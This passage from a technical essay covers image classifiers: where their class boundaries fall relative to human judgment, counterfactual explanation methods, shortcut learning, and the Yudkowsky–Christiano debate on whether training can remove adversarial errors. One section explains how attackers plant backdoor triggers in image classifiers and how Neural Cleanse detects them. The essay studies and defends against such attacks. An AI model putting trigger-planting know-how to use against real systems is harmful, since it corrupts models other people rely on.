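A third approach is to fix a path between two classes in advance and find where people and classifiers each change their answer. *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) does this with pictures that change gradually from a duck into a rabbit.

The image generator Stable Diffusion turns a text description into a list of numbers, then draws a picture from those numbers. Hu and colleagues mixed the lists for "a duck" and "a rabbit", giving the rabbit between 30% and 70% of the weight. They also varied the guidance scale, which sets how strictly the picture follows the description. Nineteen people saw 300 such pictures for half a second each and chose between the two animals. Eight ImageNet classifiers received the same pictures.

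The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each observer's answers. In its simplest form, the share of "rabbit" answers is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − α₀))).

The boundary is at α₀, where half the answers are "rabbit", and a larger β means a more abrupt switch. At a middling guidance scale of 7.5, people's boundary was at 0.48. The classifiers' boundaries were between 0.40 and 0.455, so they switched to "rabbit" while most people still saw a duck. The classifiers' curves were also somewhat steeper. Both differences appeared at every guidance scale, except that AlexNet's curve was less steep than people's at the lowest scale and the two highest. A second series, from elephant to rabbit, gave a similar result, but the classifiers' boundaries were closer to people's.

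Some of the shift may come from the labels. ImageNet has no general class for ducks, so Hu and colleagues had to use "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", whereas the three rabbit classes cover rabbits and hares more broadly. A generic duck may therefore score too low as a duck. The midpoint of the scale also depends on how the generator represents the two descriptions, so it isn't a neutral standard.

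Even so, the classifiers' boundaries were fairly close to people's on this path, which nobody had chosen to make them differ. These classifiers had no adversarial training, and a search could certainly have found a faint pattern that would change their answers without any viewer noticing it. A classifier can switch at almost the same point as people on one path and far too early on another.

### Ironing out the squiggles

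Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two writers on AI safety, argued in 2018 about whether training could ever remove such errors. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned, meaning special inputs that look typical of the training data but receive a label that people would reject. He thought no feasible amount of computing power would remove them. He also doubted that anyone would have a competitive method free of squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find by the time people tried to build human-level AI with machine learning.

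Christiano thought networks were most likely too small. Labelling every slightly altered photograph correctly takes a larger network, and hence more data, than labelling most of them correctly. He expected adversarial training to work with a large enough network and enough data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Zack Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) discusses this exchange and explains why it matters beyond image recognition. An AI system might learn from examples which actions people consider good, then search a vast number of possible actions for the one with the highest score. The search may find an action that scores well only because of an error in what the system learned, just as a search through pixel space finds a picture of a car with a high plane logit. This can happen even if the system is right about nearly all ordinary actions.

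Davis considers a classifier robust if any change that alters its label also alters what people see. The pictures by Gaziv and colleagues seemed to meet this standard, since the changes that fooled the robust network also altered what viewers saw. Davis took this as a clue that "ironing out the squiggles" might be feasible after all, but he called his own eye inexpert and said it might be too early to decide.

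Several readers disagreed. One argued that adversarial training only treats symptoms, by making a network rely less on certain features. It also needs correct labels and a measure of distance within which the label can safely be assumed to stay the same. Both are available for photographs but hard to get for human values. Asking people to label each new case would be slow, and the wormholes suggest that people's judgements can be manipulated.

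Another reader replied that networks come to resemble people as they grow. In tests that set shape against texture, one very large network classified by shape in 87 percent of cases, compared with 96 percent for people. The first reader wondered whether size alone explained this, and why it required so much data. Others questioned whether the categories that matter in practice have smooth boundaries, since whether a business plan will succeed might depend on tiny details. Someone also pointed out that KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go mainly by playing against itself, is still vulnerable to adversarial attacks, so the problem isn't confined to networks that learn from human labels.

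Reznik's team found robust networks that disagree with people about pictures on which people agree with each other, and the more robust networks showed no sign of agreeing with people more. This weakens Davis's inference, which relied on transfer. It also fits Yudkowsky's expectation that a search will keep finding errors, although he had in mind inputs that look typical, and some of these pictures look odd.

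The experiment doesn't refute Christiano, whose prediction was about altered versions of natural images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that larger networks and more data have helped with those images. Even if adversarial training did everything Christiano hoped for on images close to ordinary photographs, it could still leave the class boundaries in the wrong place elsewhere.

Reznik's team suggests a different kind of training for those regions. A generative classifier learns what the pictures in each class look like, then picks the class most likely to have produced a given picture. On digits and CIFAR-10, such classifiers predicted people's choices on controversial stimuli better than classifiers that had learned only to tell the classes apart. It is still unknown whether they would also draw boundaries more like people's among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

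## What happens when the changed image must look realistic?

Reznik's team kept its pictures recognisable by searching only among those that BigGAN could produce. A search for the smallest change can be limited in a similar way. The result is a counterfactual image, a realistic version of a photograph altered just enough that the classifier labels it differently.

Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, write the problem as the familiar minimisation with one more condition:

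*Minimise the distance between x and x′, subject to the classifier labelling x′ "plane" and q(x′) being at least ε.*

Here x is the photograph of a car, x′ is the altered picture, q(x′) is how probable x′ is among real photographs of planes, and ε is a threshold. Nobody can calculate q for real photographs, so in practice researchers use a generator instead, which is a network that has learned to produce pictures like those in a collection.

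The changed image x′ depends heavily on whether it must be a probable photograph of the target class or of anything at all, and published methods differ on this. If x′ must be a probable photograph of a plane, it will almost certainly have wings, even if the classifier uses only the sky. A car under a bluer sky may be enough if x′ can be a probable photograph of anything.

### From ExplainGAN to diffusion models

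*ExplainGAN* (Samangouei, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018) trains a generator to explain a single classifier with two classes. The generator takes a photograph and returns a version from the other class, along with a mask marking which pixels to replace. To make the pictures realistic, the generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish them from real ones. The classifier must also give them the new label. Other loss terms encourage a small, smooth mask and discourage changes outside it.

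In photographs of celebrities, ExplainGAN added or removed glasses and moustaches and changed little else. In ultrasound images of the heart, it mainly changed the right ventricle and the outline of the sac around the heart. Samangouei and colleagues concluded that the classifier used these parts to tell two standard views apart.

The heart classifier was trained on 2,000 images and ExplainGAN on 60,000. For faces, the classifier was trained on 2,000 images and ExplainGAN on 160,000, so the generator could learn far more about glasses than the classifier could.

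Some later methods of this type needed a separate model for every pair of classes. Sevellec and colleagues calculate that one of them, C3LT, would need 499,500 models to cover ImageNet. A single diffusion model, like the one Kawar and colleagues steered with classifiers, can cover all the classes.

In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) start from the original photograph instead of pure noise. They add half of the noise that would erase it completely, then remove this noise in 100 steps, steering each step towards the new class. The rough layout of the photograph survives, while finer details can change. They chose a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, which can't be told to generate a particular class, such as planes, so that everything specific to the class would come from the classifier.

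### One guided step

At each step, the diffusion model looks at the noisy picture and proposes a range of slightly cleaner ones, with mean μ and spread Σ. Guidance shifts the mean:

1. Estimate the finished picture from the noisy one. The classifier has usually learned only from clean photographs, so its response to noisy ones is unreliable.
2. Calculate a, the change to the noisy picture that would raise the log-probability of "plane" fastest, as the classifier judges it on the estimate.
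3. Calculate d, the change that would take the estimate away from the original photograph fastest. Distance here is L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all the values, which favours changing few of them.
4. Scale a and d to length 1, and replace μ with μ + Σ‖μ‖(0.1a − 0.15d).
5. Draw the next picture at random around the new mean.

The scaling in step 4 lets the same two weights work for different images and classifiers, even if one classifier's gradients are much larger than another's.

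The estimate in step 1 is a weak point. According to *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a good estimate requires many extra denoising steps, while errors in a quick one can make the classifier's gradient unstable. The paper's method stays at one noise level, uses a network that predicts the clean picture in a single pass, and stops once the target class is probable enough.

With an ordinary classifier, step 2 causes a more serious problem. The gradient points towards the same faint patterns that make up ordinary smallest changes. These patterns raise the probability of "plane" while moving the image only a very short distance, so the closeness term barely penalizes them, and the diffusion model evidently doesn't remove them all. When Augustin and colleagues used an ordinary network called Swin to turn a ladybird into a weevil, the picture barely changed, even though Swin's confidence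 in "weevil" reached 99 percent.

They therefore brought in a robust network as a helper. If its gradient lies within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's, the search follows the robust gradient. Otherwise it follows the closest direction to the robust gradient that is still within 30 degrees of the ordinary one:

0.87 v + 0.50 p,

where v is the ordinary gradient, p is the part of the robust gradient at right angles to it, and both have length 1. (The numbers are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees.) Moving a short way in this direction still raises the ordinary classifier's probability of "plane". With the helper, Swin was again 99 percent confident in "weevil", and this time the picture was a realistic one with visible changes.

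But v on its own produced almost nothing visible, so the visible features may well come from p, and hence from the robust network. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) presents a later method that doesn't need the robust network. It first identifies the region that matters most for the change of class, then prunes the ordinary classifier's gradient and uses a diffusion model to make the result realistic.

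### Other meanings of "smallest"

Several recent methods measure the change differently, or change something other than pixels.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, don't use a generator. To turn a brain scan labelled "healthy" into one labelled "tumour", they find the most similar scan that the classifier labels "tumour". They have already identified a small set of pixels responsible for that scan's label by covering parts of the scan and rerunning the classifier. They then shift the values inside a small rectangle of the healthy scan, step by step, towards the values of those pixels, and try a larger rectangle if the label doesn't change. The result need not look like a real tumour. They argue that someone auditing a classifier learns more from a changed image that stays close to the original and is labelled "tumour"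 than from a realistic one.

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, measure the change in the classifier's last internal layer. The logits are weighted sums of the numbers in this layer, so the boundary between two classes is flat there and the exact formula for linear classifiers applies. Let z be the list of numbers for a photograph, w the target class's weights minus the present class's, and b the difference between their constants. Their method, Mirror-CFE, moves along

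z − 2k(w·z + b) w / ‖w‖².

At k = ½ the point lies on the boundary, and the formula gives the smallest change. At k = 1 the point is the mirror image of the starting point, and the two classes have swapped their relative probabilities. A decoder turns each point along the way into a picture.

When Chowdhury and colleagues trained the decoder to keep its pictures close to the original, it learned to add invisible noise. They replaced this requirement with one that keeps the ratios of distances between pictures similar to the ratios in the internal layer. They still judged many of the clothing and blood cell pictures just beyond the boundary to be adversarial examples. To test for such noise automatically, they blur each picture and check whether the classifier still gives it the new label. It did for 99 percent of these pictures, so the test seems to miss much of what a viewer would notice.

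Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, treat the pictures a generator can produce as a curved surface, where the shortest route between two points follows the curve, as it does on a globe. They measure distance on this surface by how much a robust network's internal responses change. They start with a chain of pictures from, for example, a photograph of a cat to a photograph of a dog, and adjust the pictures in between to minimise the sum of the squared differences in response between neighbours. Then they let the dog end change too, and add a term for the classifier's label to the sum. Periodically, they find the picture closest to the cat among those the classifier already labels as a dog, and cut the chain there.

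In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) built a diffusion model with an internal layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" and "young". To change a face, they switch a concept on or off and let the model redraw the picture. A mask based on a classifier's gradient limits which parts of the picture the model can redraw.

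The table compares most of these methods with a competing method on the same images. LPIPS measures how differently a trained network responds to two pictures, so a lower score means a closer match. The realism scores are versions of the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), and lower is also better. Because the versions differ, only rows for the same images are comparable.

| Images | Method | New label reached | Closeness | Realism |
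|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Chowdhury and colleagues, just past the boundary | 100% | LPIPS 0.17 | 3.25 |
| | C3LT | 100% | LPIPS 0.25 | 8.95 |
| Animal faces | Zaher and colleagues | 95% | LPIPS 0.24 | 8.3 |
| | REVISE, which penalises pixel distance | 98% | LPIPS 0.85 | 18.5 |
| Celebrity faces | Oueslati and colleagues | 97.9% | L1 0.0156 | 11.42 |
| | A version of Augustin and colleagues' method | 99.8% | L1 0.0227 | 11.65 |

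Kelly and colleagues measured how often they could change an image's label within a distance limit, and did not score realism. They succeeded for 85 percent of 560 brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67 percent of 277 skin images within 0.48. The diffusion model they compared against also changed labels, but its images were much farther from the originals.

The choice of measure again matters a lot for the animal faces. REVISE's images were closer to the originals by L2 distance between pixels than those from Zaher and colleagues' method (0.73 against 1.14), but Zaher and colleagues classed the REVISE images they displayed as adversarial examples.

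### CounterFlow on CIFAR-10

CounterFlow generates counterfactual images for the small pictures in CIFAR-10. Its examples include a car turned into a ship and a truck turned into a car. The background mostly stays the same, and the new object often keeps the old one's colours and orientation.

To learn the step from car to plane, the network receives a batch of pictures that the classifier labels "car" and another that it labels "plane". An autoencoder matches each car with the plane whose compressed code is most similar. The network then learns to move pictures along the straight line from each car to its matched plane. A second training term rewards the network when the classifier labels the moved picture "plane". One network learns all 90 ordered pairs of classes this way. After training, it transforms a new photograph in 40 small moves, using the classifier only for the starting label.

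The classifier, an ordinary network with an accuracy of 94.8 percent, gave all of the resulting pictures the intended label. Their FID to real pictures of the target class was 62.5, compared with 115.0 for C3LT. FastDiME, a fast diffusion method, reached the intended label for only 16 percent of pictures.

Sevellec and colleagues also recorded the classifier's label along the way. In most of their examples, the label changed early, and the remaining moves only made the new object more convincing. The finished ship therefore differs from the original car by much more than was needed to change the label. An image from just after the switch would be a better guide to the boundary, though it would look less like a ship.

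### Whose wings are they?

Suppose one classifier recognises planes by their wings and another by blue sky. A generator trained on thousands of plane images will tend to draw wings and sky together. Both classifiers will label the resulting image a plane, so a person looking at it can't tell which cue either of them used. Kelly and colleagues describe the difficulty as explaining one black box with another.

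Every counterfactual image changes the classifier's label by definition, so the label change doesn't show that one counterfactual is better than another. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), three methods each turned a handwritten 9 into an image that the same classifier labeled a 7. The most convincing 7 came from REVISE, the only one of the three that used a generator, so that image depended on the generator as well as the classifier.

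A generator doesn't reliably prevent adversarial changes either. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) points out that most leading methods accept any change that the generator allows and that flips the label, and the smallest such change may still be an adversarial example. A counterfactual image can therefore mislead by showing features the classifier ignores or by hiding those it responds to.

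One way to separate the effects of the two networks is to keep the generator and swap the classifier. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, did this with Augustin and colleagues' method and seven classifiers, including an untrained AlexNet with random weights. They altered 300 ImageNet photographs towards 11 target classes, with and without the robust helper, and made 92,400 pictures. A committee of other classifiers judged the pictures in place of people.

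With the helper, the images changed in meaningful ways even when the network being explained was the random one. That network never gave them the target label and had no cues to contribute, so the changes must have come from the helper and the diffusion model. For most of the ordinary classifiers, the method produced adversarial examples. I find this the clearest evidence that a convincing counterfactual image can reveal almost nothing about the classifier it is meant to explain.

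CounterFlow's own tests also support this. When Sevellec and colleagues removed the training term that rewards getting the new label from the classifier, 68.9 percent of the pictures still got that label. The classifier was then used only to sort the training pictures into classes, which the true labels could have done almost as well. So for more than two-thirds of the pictures, learning what the target class looks like was enough to change the label.

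Sevellec and colleagues also ran CounterFlow on a deliberately impaired copy of the classifier, which was 86.3 percent accurate. Again every picture got the intended label, and the FID hardly changed (64.0 instead of 62.5). They consider it a strength that the method works for any classifier. But a picture meant to explain a particular classifier should change when the classifier does, and FID can't show whether these pictures did. Results differed more with a robust classifier. Only 83.5 percent of the pictures got the intended label, but the FID fell to 55.7, the best in the tests.

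The generator can also fail to show changes that the classifier would accept. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to photographs of women, a combination that is very rare in their training images. The rival diffusion method drew beards that the classifier recognised in 74.8 percent of cases, although they looked pasted on. The concept-based method succeeded in 1.3 percent of cases and mostly left the faces unchanged. Someone who saw only its pictures might conclude that the classifier never recognises a beard on a woman's face, when in fact the generator had rarely drawn one.

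Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, got results that depended much more on the classifier. They used BigGAN to generate an image of one class, such as a volcano, and searched for the smallest change to BigGAN's internal activations that would make a classifier assign the image to another class, picked at random. The generator itself did not push the image towards the new class. To change the classification from "volcano" to "goldfish", the search darkened the sky, added erupting lava and a rocky outcrop, and altered the texture of the trees, without adding a goldfish.

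Changing BigGAN's early layers affects coarse features such as shape and layout, while changing its late layers affects fine texture. The average size of the change needed depended strongly on the classifier:

| Classifier | Change to the first six layers | Change to the last six layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 89 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary | 97 | 24 |
| ResNet50, robust (L2 training) | 33 | 141 |
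| ResNet50, robust (L-infinity training) | 29 | 102 |

Sizes are comparable only within a column. Small changes in texture altered the ordinary ResNet50's classification, but large changes in shape and layout did not. The robust versions of the same design showed the opposite pattern. The generator and the search were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the classifiers. Dunn and colleagues suggest that robust networks have to rely more on coarse features. A generator can therefore be useful for comparing classifiers, as long as it doesn't also supply the target class.

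Another kind of test keeps the altered picture and changes the classifier. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) checks whether a retrained copy of the classifier also gives the altered picture the new label. This detects adversarial bugs, but it can't detect wings that came from the generator rather than the classifier, because a retrained copy would presumably give that picture the new label too.

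A change is harder to attribute to the generator when the resulting picture lacks the obvious object. The blog Machine Learning for Science describes a picture that Augustin and colleagues' method altered towards "bee". It gained flowers but no bees, and many of the training photographs for that class contain flowers. The diffusion model had no labels linking flowers to "bee", so the association must have come from a classifier. If the robust helper was used, it could have been the source, since it was also trained on ImageNet.

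## Can the change expose cues the classifier should not use?

A classifier may learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the object. For example, it may use flowers to recognise bees or blue sky to recognise planes. If the smallest change that makes it label a car as a plane is to colour the background blue, the classifier may be relying on sky, and it could then fail to recognise a plane in a hangar.

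The smallest change in pixels is unlikely to show a blue background, even if the classifier relies on sky. Raising the blue value by 0.3 in half of a CIFAR-10 picture is a change of 6.8 in L2 distance, much larger than the faint patterns that a search finds first. The same is true of painting on wings. Larger changes, computed on a robust network or with a generator, are more likely to show a blue background, but the blue may not come from the classifier.

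### How much do backgrounds matter?

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated objects from their backgrounds in ImageNet photographs of nine broad classes, including dogs, insects and vehicles. They then pasted the objects onto other backgrounds. The table gives the accuracy of one network design, ResNet-50, after training on all of ImageNet or on the nine classes only:

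| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Random guessing would be right 11 percent of the time. The second and third rows differ only in whether the background fits the object, and a background that didn't fit lowered accuracy by 6 points for one network and 14 for the other. The ImageNet network lost another 14 points between the first row and the second, where the background still fits, so the cutting and pasting probably caused much of its total loss.

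Xiao and colleagues also looked for the background most likely to mislead the classifier about each object. For 87.5 percent of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class. A single insect background could make it label up to 52 percent of the non-insect objects "insect".

Newer networks still have this problem. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on objects pasted into scenes from which the original object had been removed. They ranked the scenes by how closely the removed object's class was related to the pasted object's, based on the class weights learned by ten classifiers. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower in the least related scenes than in the most related. When no object was pasted in, six representative models still named the removed object 13.3 percent of the time, choosing among 1,000 classes.

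Nature scenes caused most of the interference, while in some scenes with human surroundings, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene. Bersch and colleagues also found that one model made many errors even though parts of the network had recognised the object. So a classifier that labels a car under a blue sky as a plane may still have detected the car.

These averages make a sky shortcut plausible, but they don't measure how much sky matters for planes. To measure that, we would take cars from photographs that were not used in the search and paste them onto skies from photographs of planes. We would also paste the same cars onto roads from other car photographs, to measure the effect of pasting, and onto a background as unusual for a car as sky, such as open sea, to measure the effect of an odd setting. If the label "plane" appears much more often with sky than with either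 road or sea, the classifier is using sky. We would count only "plane" errors, since labeling a car "ship" is not evidence of a shortcut for planes. We could also paste planes onto roads and count how many lose the "plane" label.

### Planted shortcuts

A backdoor is a shortcut that someone has planted in a classifier on purpose. Researchers can use it to check whether a search finds the right answer, which is difficult with natural shortcuts because nobody has a list of them. The attacker stamps a small pattern, called a trigger, onto some training images and relabels them as a chosen class. The trained network labels normal images correctly but assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class.

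Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, search for backdoors with a variant of the smallest change. They look for a single pattern that moves images of all other classes into the target class. A pattern consists of a colour Δ for each pixel and a mask m, with values from 0 to 1, that sets how much of the original pixel the colour replaces:

new pixel = (1 − m) × old pixel + m × Δ.

The method has three steps:

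1. For one class, say "plane", find the mask and colours that minimise the network's loss for the label "plane" plus λ times the sum of the mask values. The search adjusts λ so that over 99 percent of the images become "plane".
2. Do the same for every other class.
3. Compare the sums of the mask values, and flag any class whose pattern is abnormally small.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes each pattern as the smallest "shortcut" into its class. An ordinary network also has single patterns that fool it on most images, so such a pattern is suspicious only if its size is unusual compared with the patterns for other classes.

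As an invented example of step 3, suppose the pattern for "plane" has a size of 18 pixels and those for the other nine classes have sizes of 60, 64, 68, 70, 74, 78, 80, 86 and 90. The median size is 72, and the median distance from it is 8. Wang and colleagues multiply this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 11.86. "Plane" is 54 below the median, so its anomaly index is 54 / 11.86, or 4.55. The next smallest pattern has an index of 1.01. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median, so here it flags only "plane".

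Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while the matching networks without backdoors stayed below 2. The method flagged the right class every time, but it also flagged 23 harmless classes in one face network and one in another.

The patterns it found were smaller than the planted triggers, sometimes by a wide margin:

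| Network | Size of the trigger (pixels) | Size of the pattern found |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 25 | 23 |
| Faces of 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Faces of 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces of 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574 |

In the first four networks, the pattern appeared in the same place as the planted square, but in the last two it appeared elsewhere and looked different. The attackers had designed the trigger for those two networks to excite particular units inside the network, and a much smaller pattern could apparently excite them too. The search can therefore detect a shortcut without showing what the attacker planted.

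Wang and colleagues' retraining results help show whether the patterns used the same shortcut as the triggers. They briefly trained each network on images that carried the reconstructed pattern but kept their correct labels. Afterwards the original triggers worked on at most 6.7 percent of images, compared with at least 97 percent before. In the first four networks, the triggers still worked on over 93 percent of images after the same retraining without the pattern, so pattern and trigger must have had a lot in common. In the last two, retraining without the pattern also disabled most of the backdoor, so we can learn little about the pattern from the result.

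The method misses several kinds of shortcut. When the planted square covered more than about a fifth of a traffic sign picture, its pattern was no longer unusually small. The outlier rule also failed once more than 8 of the 43 traffic sign classes had backdoors. When one class had nine triggers, a single run found only one. *Pick your Poison* (2023) adds that the search can get stuck and miss even the small patches it was meant to find.

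The same paper reports the opposite error on CIFAR-10, where the reconstructed pattern for "airplane" looked like an actual airplane. Such a pattern works because the network recognises planes, so a pattern that moves every image into a class is not necessarily a shortcut.

Neural Cleanse would probably miss a sky shortcut. Sky often fills much of a photograph, so its pattern would be large. If ships also depended on water and deer on grass, several classes would have the same weakness and none would stand out. A trigger might also work only on cars. To find such triggers, Wang and colleagues propose searching separately for each pair of classes, which worked in a test on digits. This version is closest to the change from car to plane, but it still looks for one pattern that works on all cars.

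### From a picture to a prediction

Finding natural shortcuts requires a search that produces changes people can describe. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made their changes inside the image generator BigGAN. In the simplest version, BigGAN draws a square patch that covers a sixteenth of a photograph. The search adjusts the generator's internal values until the patch moves many different photographs into the target class, wherever it is placed. It also penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels to discourage patterns that look like noise.

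A patch computed to make a ResNet50 classify bees as flies contained coloured circles. This suggests that the classifier mistakes a bee with colourful balls for a fly, but the circles might be irrelevant and the patch might work through some hidden pattern. Casper and colleagues therefore looked for natural objects that resembled the circles and pasted them into photographs of bees. Adding a traffic light changed the classification of one photograph from "bee" with 55 percent confidence to "fly" with 97 percent. The traffic light was not computed to fool the network, so a hidden pattern is a much less likely explanation.

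The search also produced different patches for "fly" when it started from traffic lights instead of bees. Casper and colleagues then generated pictures that the network scored as most typical of flies, without reference to bees, and found little in them that resembled a traffic light. Similarly, a change from car to plane might reveal a cue that a typical "plane" picture would not contain.

The size of the effect is hard to judge. For most pairs of classes, Casper and colleagues allowed themselves up to ten natural objects, and they show the six photographs out of 50 in which confidence in the target class rose most. They call this evaluation a proof of concept. Measuring how often a traffic light makes the classifier mistake a bee for a fly would require choosing the object in advance and reporting the results for every photograph, and for unrelated objects of the same size.

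*Adversarial Doodles* (Nara and Matsui, 2023) used a simpler kind of change, which anyone can copy by hand. A computer draws one or three thin black curves on a photograph and adjusts them until the classifier gives it any different label. After that, the computer also tries to shrink the area the curves cover. Throughout the search, it slightly shifts and distorts the curves so that they will still change the label when a person draws them a little differently.

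They tested two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, on 400 photographs each from a collection with 101 classes. Twenty people then copied the successful drawings onto the photographs:

| Network | Curves | The computer's drawing changed the label | The copy by hand also did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 of 400 | 52 of 64 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 of 400 | 208 of 247 |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 of 400 | 35 of 53 |
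| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 of 400 | 131 of 171 |

A single line was enough to change the network's classification of about one photograph in seven. The true share may be higher, since the search can get stuck and miss a line that would work. Most of the lines it found still worked when copied by hand, but their effect depended strongly on the network. Of the hand-drawn copies that fooled one network, only 17 to 27 percent also fooled the other.

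Nara and Matsui turned some of the drawings into rules and tried them on other photographs. Three small circles on a helicopter made ResNet-50 classify it as an airplane, and one curve on a leopard's body made it classify the leopard as a mayfly. The paper gives examples in which the rules worked but no success rate.

A rule of this kind doesn't explain why the label changes. The circles might look like part of an airplane to the network, or they might cover something it needs to recognise a helicopter. In one photograph of a crab, the curves hid the part of the animal that had most influenced the network's output. According to a heat map of influential pixels, the network then relied on a leg, which looked like an ant's, and labelled the image "ant". Drawing the same circles on an empty background, or covering the same spots with a neutral colour, would help distinguish the two explanations.

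In both studies, the researchers themselves used the altered images to predict errors on new photographs. The twenty volunteers only copied drawings. A better test would be to show altered images to people who had no part in making them, ask which new photographs the classifier will get wrong, and compare their answers with those of people who had seen only ordinary examples. Casper and colleagues were working on a related benchmark that measures how well such tools help people rediscover planted triggers.

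### Counterfactual images compared with other methods

Once we know which shortcut a classifier uses, we can change the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on pictures of that kind rose by 17.3 points. Counterfactual images can be used to change the training data in this way when nobody knows the shortcut beforehand.

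*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared one such method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), with four others. In one task, a network had to tell smiling faces from non-smiling ones. A watermark in the corner was bold in 98 percent of the smiling pictures and faint in 98 percent of the rest, so only 16 of the 800 training images broke the pattern. The network learned to rely on the watermark. On a test set where the watermark was uninformative, the network got 51.3 percent right, barely better than guessing.

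CFKD repairs the network as follows:

1. A diffusion model alters each picture in four ways that change the network's label.
2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, judges whether each altered face has really started or stopped smiling.
3. If the expression is the same and only something else has changed, such as the watermark, the picture joins the training set with its original label.
4. The network's last layer trains on the enlarged set.

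Of the other four methods, two give more weight to the rare images that break the pattern, and two locate the shortcut in the network's internal layers and suppress it. All four need labels that show which images contain the shortcut.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut, weighted equally. In the "both classes" versions, the shortcut points to the right class in 98 percent of images. In the "one class" versions, only one class has this imbalance.

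| Task and shortcut | Before repair | Best of the four others | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background, both classes | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| The same, one class | 68.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling; watermark, both classes | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| The same, one class | 59.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair; gender, both classes | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| The same, one class | 76.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
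| Cancer in tissue; colour cast, both classes | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| The same, one class | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases and second in two. In the remaining case, a tissue dataset, it brought no improvement. These results measure how well the classifier was repaired, so they are only indirect evidence that the counterfactual images showed the shortcut. But CFKD adds only images that the teacher has rejected as false changes, and it could hardly have helped so much if those images had not changed the shortcut.

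The comparison may favour CFKD, which Bender helped to develop. Its teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, in which the shortcut was useless, and a human expert might judge less consistently. But the four other methods had correct labels for the shortcut, which people seldom have in practice. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain such labels automatically by grouping heat maps of the pixels that influenced each decision. This gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and the four methods usually did worse with them than with the correct labels. For hair colour, the heat maps often grouped by background colour instead of gender, so background colour may be another, unintended shortcut.

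CFKD needed the most computation of the five methods, and all the tasks had only two classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so there would be 90 ordered pairs to cover. The teacher's job also varies in difficulty. Almost anyone can see that a car under a bluer sky is still a car, but judging an altered tissue sample requires a pathologist.

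## What do such changes show about the shape of class regions?

The length of the smallest change is the distance from one photograph to the boundary of the car region. In the linear example, that distance is only 0.90, yet the car region is everything on one side of a flat surface, so it is in one piece and has no holes. A distance of only a few grey levels therefore does not show that a car region is made of many tiny, separate pieces, each holding a photograph or two.

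Topology is the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, such as whether a region is in one piece and whether it has holes. Distance and curvature belong to geometry. If the smallest change is short, that shows only that the boundary is close, which is a geometric fact. The boundary can be close to every photograph even when the region is in one piece, or distant when the region is in a thousand pieces, if the pieces are large and the photographs lie near their centres. To study topology, researchers have to move around inside a region instead of looking for the nearest way out.

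### Finding a path between two cars

Two images lie in the same piece of the car region if a continuous path joins them and every image along it gets the label "car". Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, searched for such paths in CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. Their algorithm builds a path from straight segments:

1. Blend the two images half and half to get the midpoint between them.
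2. If the network doesn't label the midpoint "car", add the smallest change that makes it do so.
3. Check the labels of sample points along the two straight lines that join the midpoint to the original images.
4. If any sample has another label, repeat the procedure on each half of the path.

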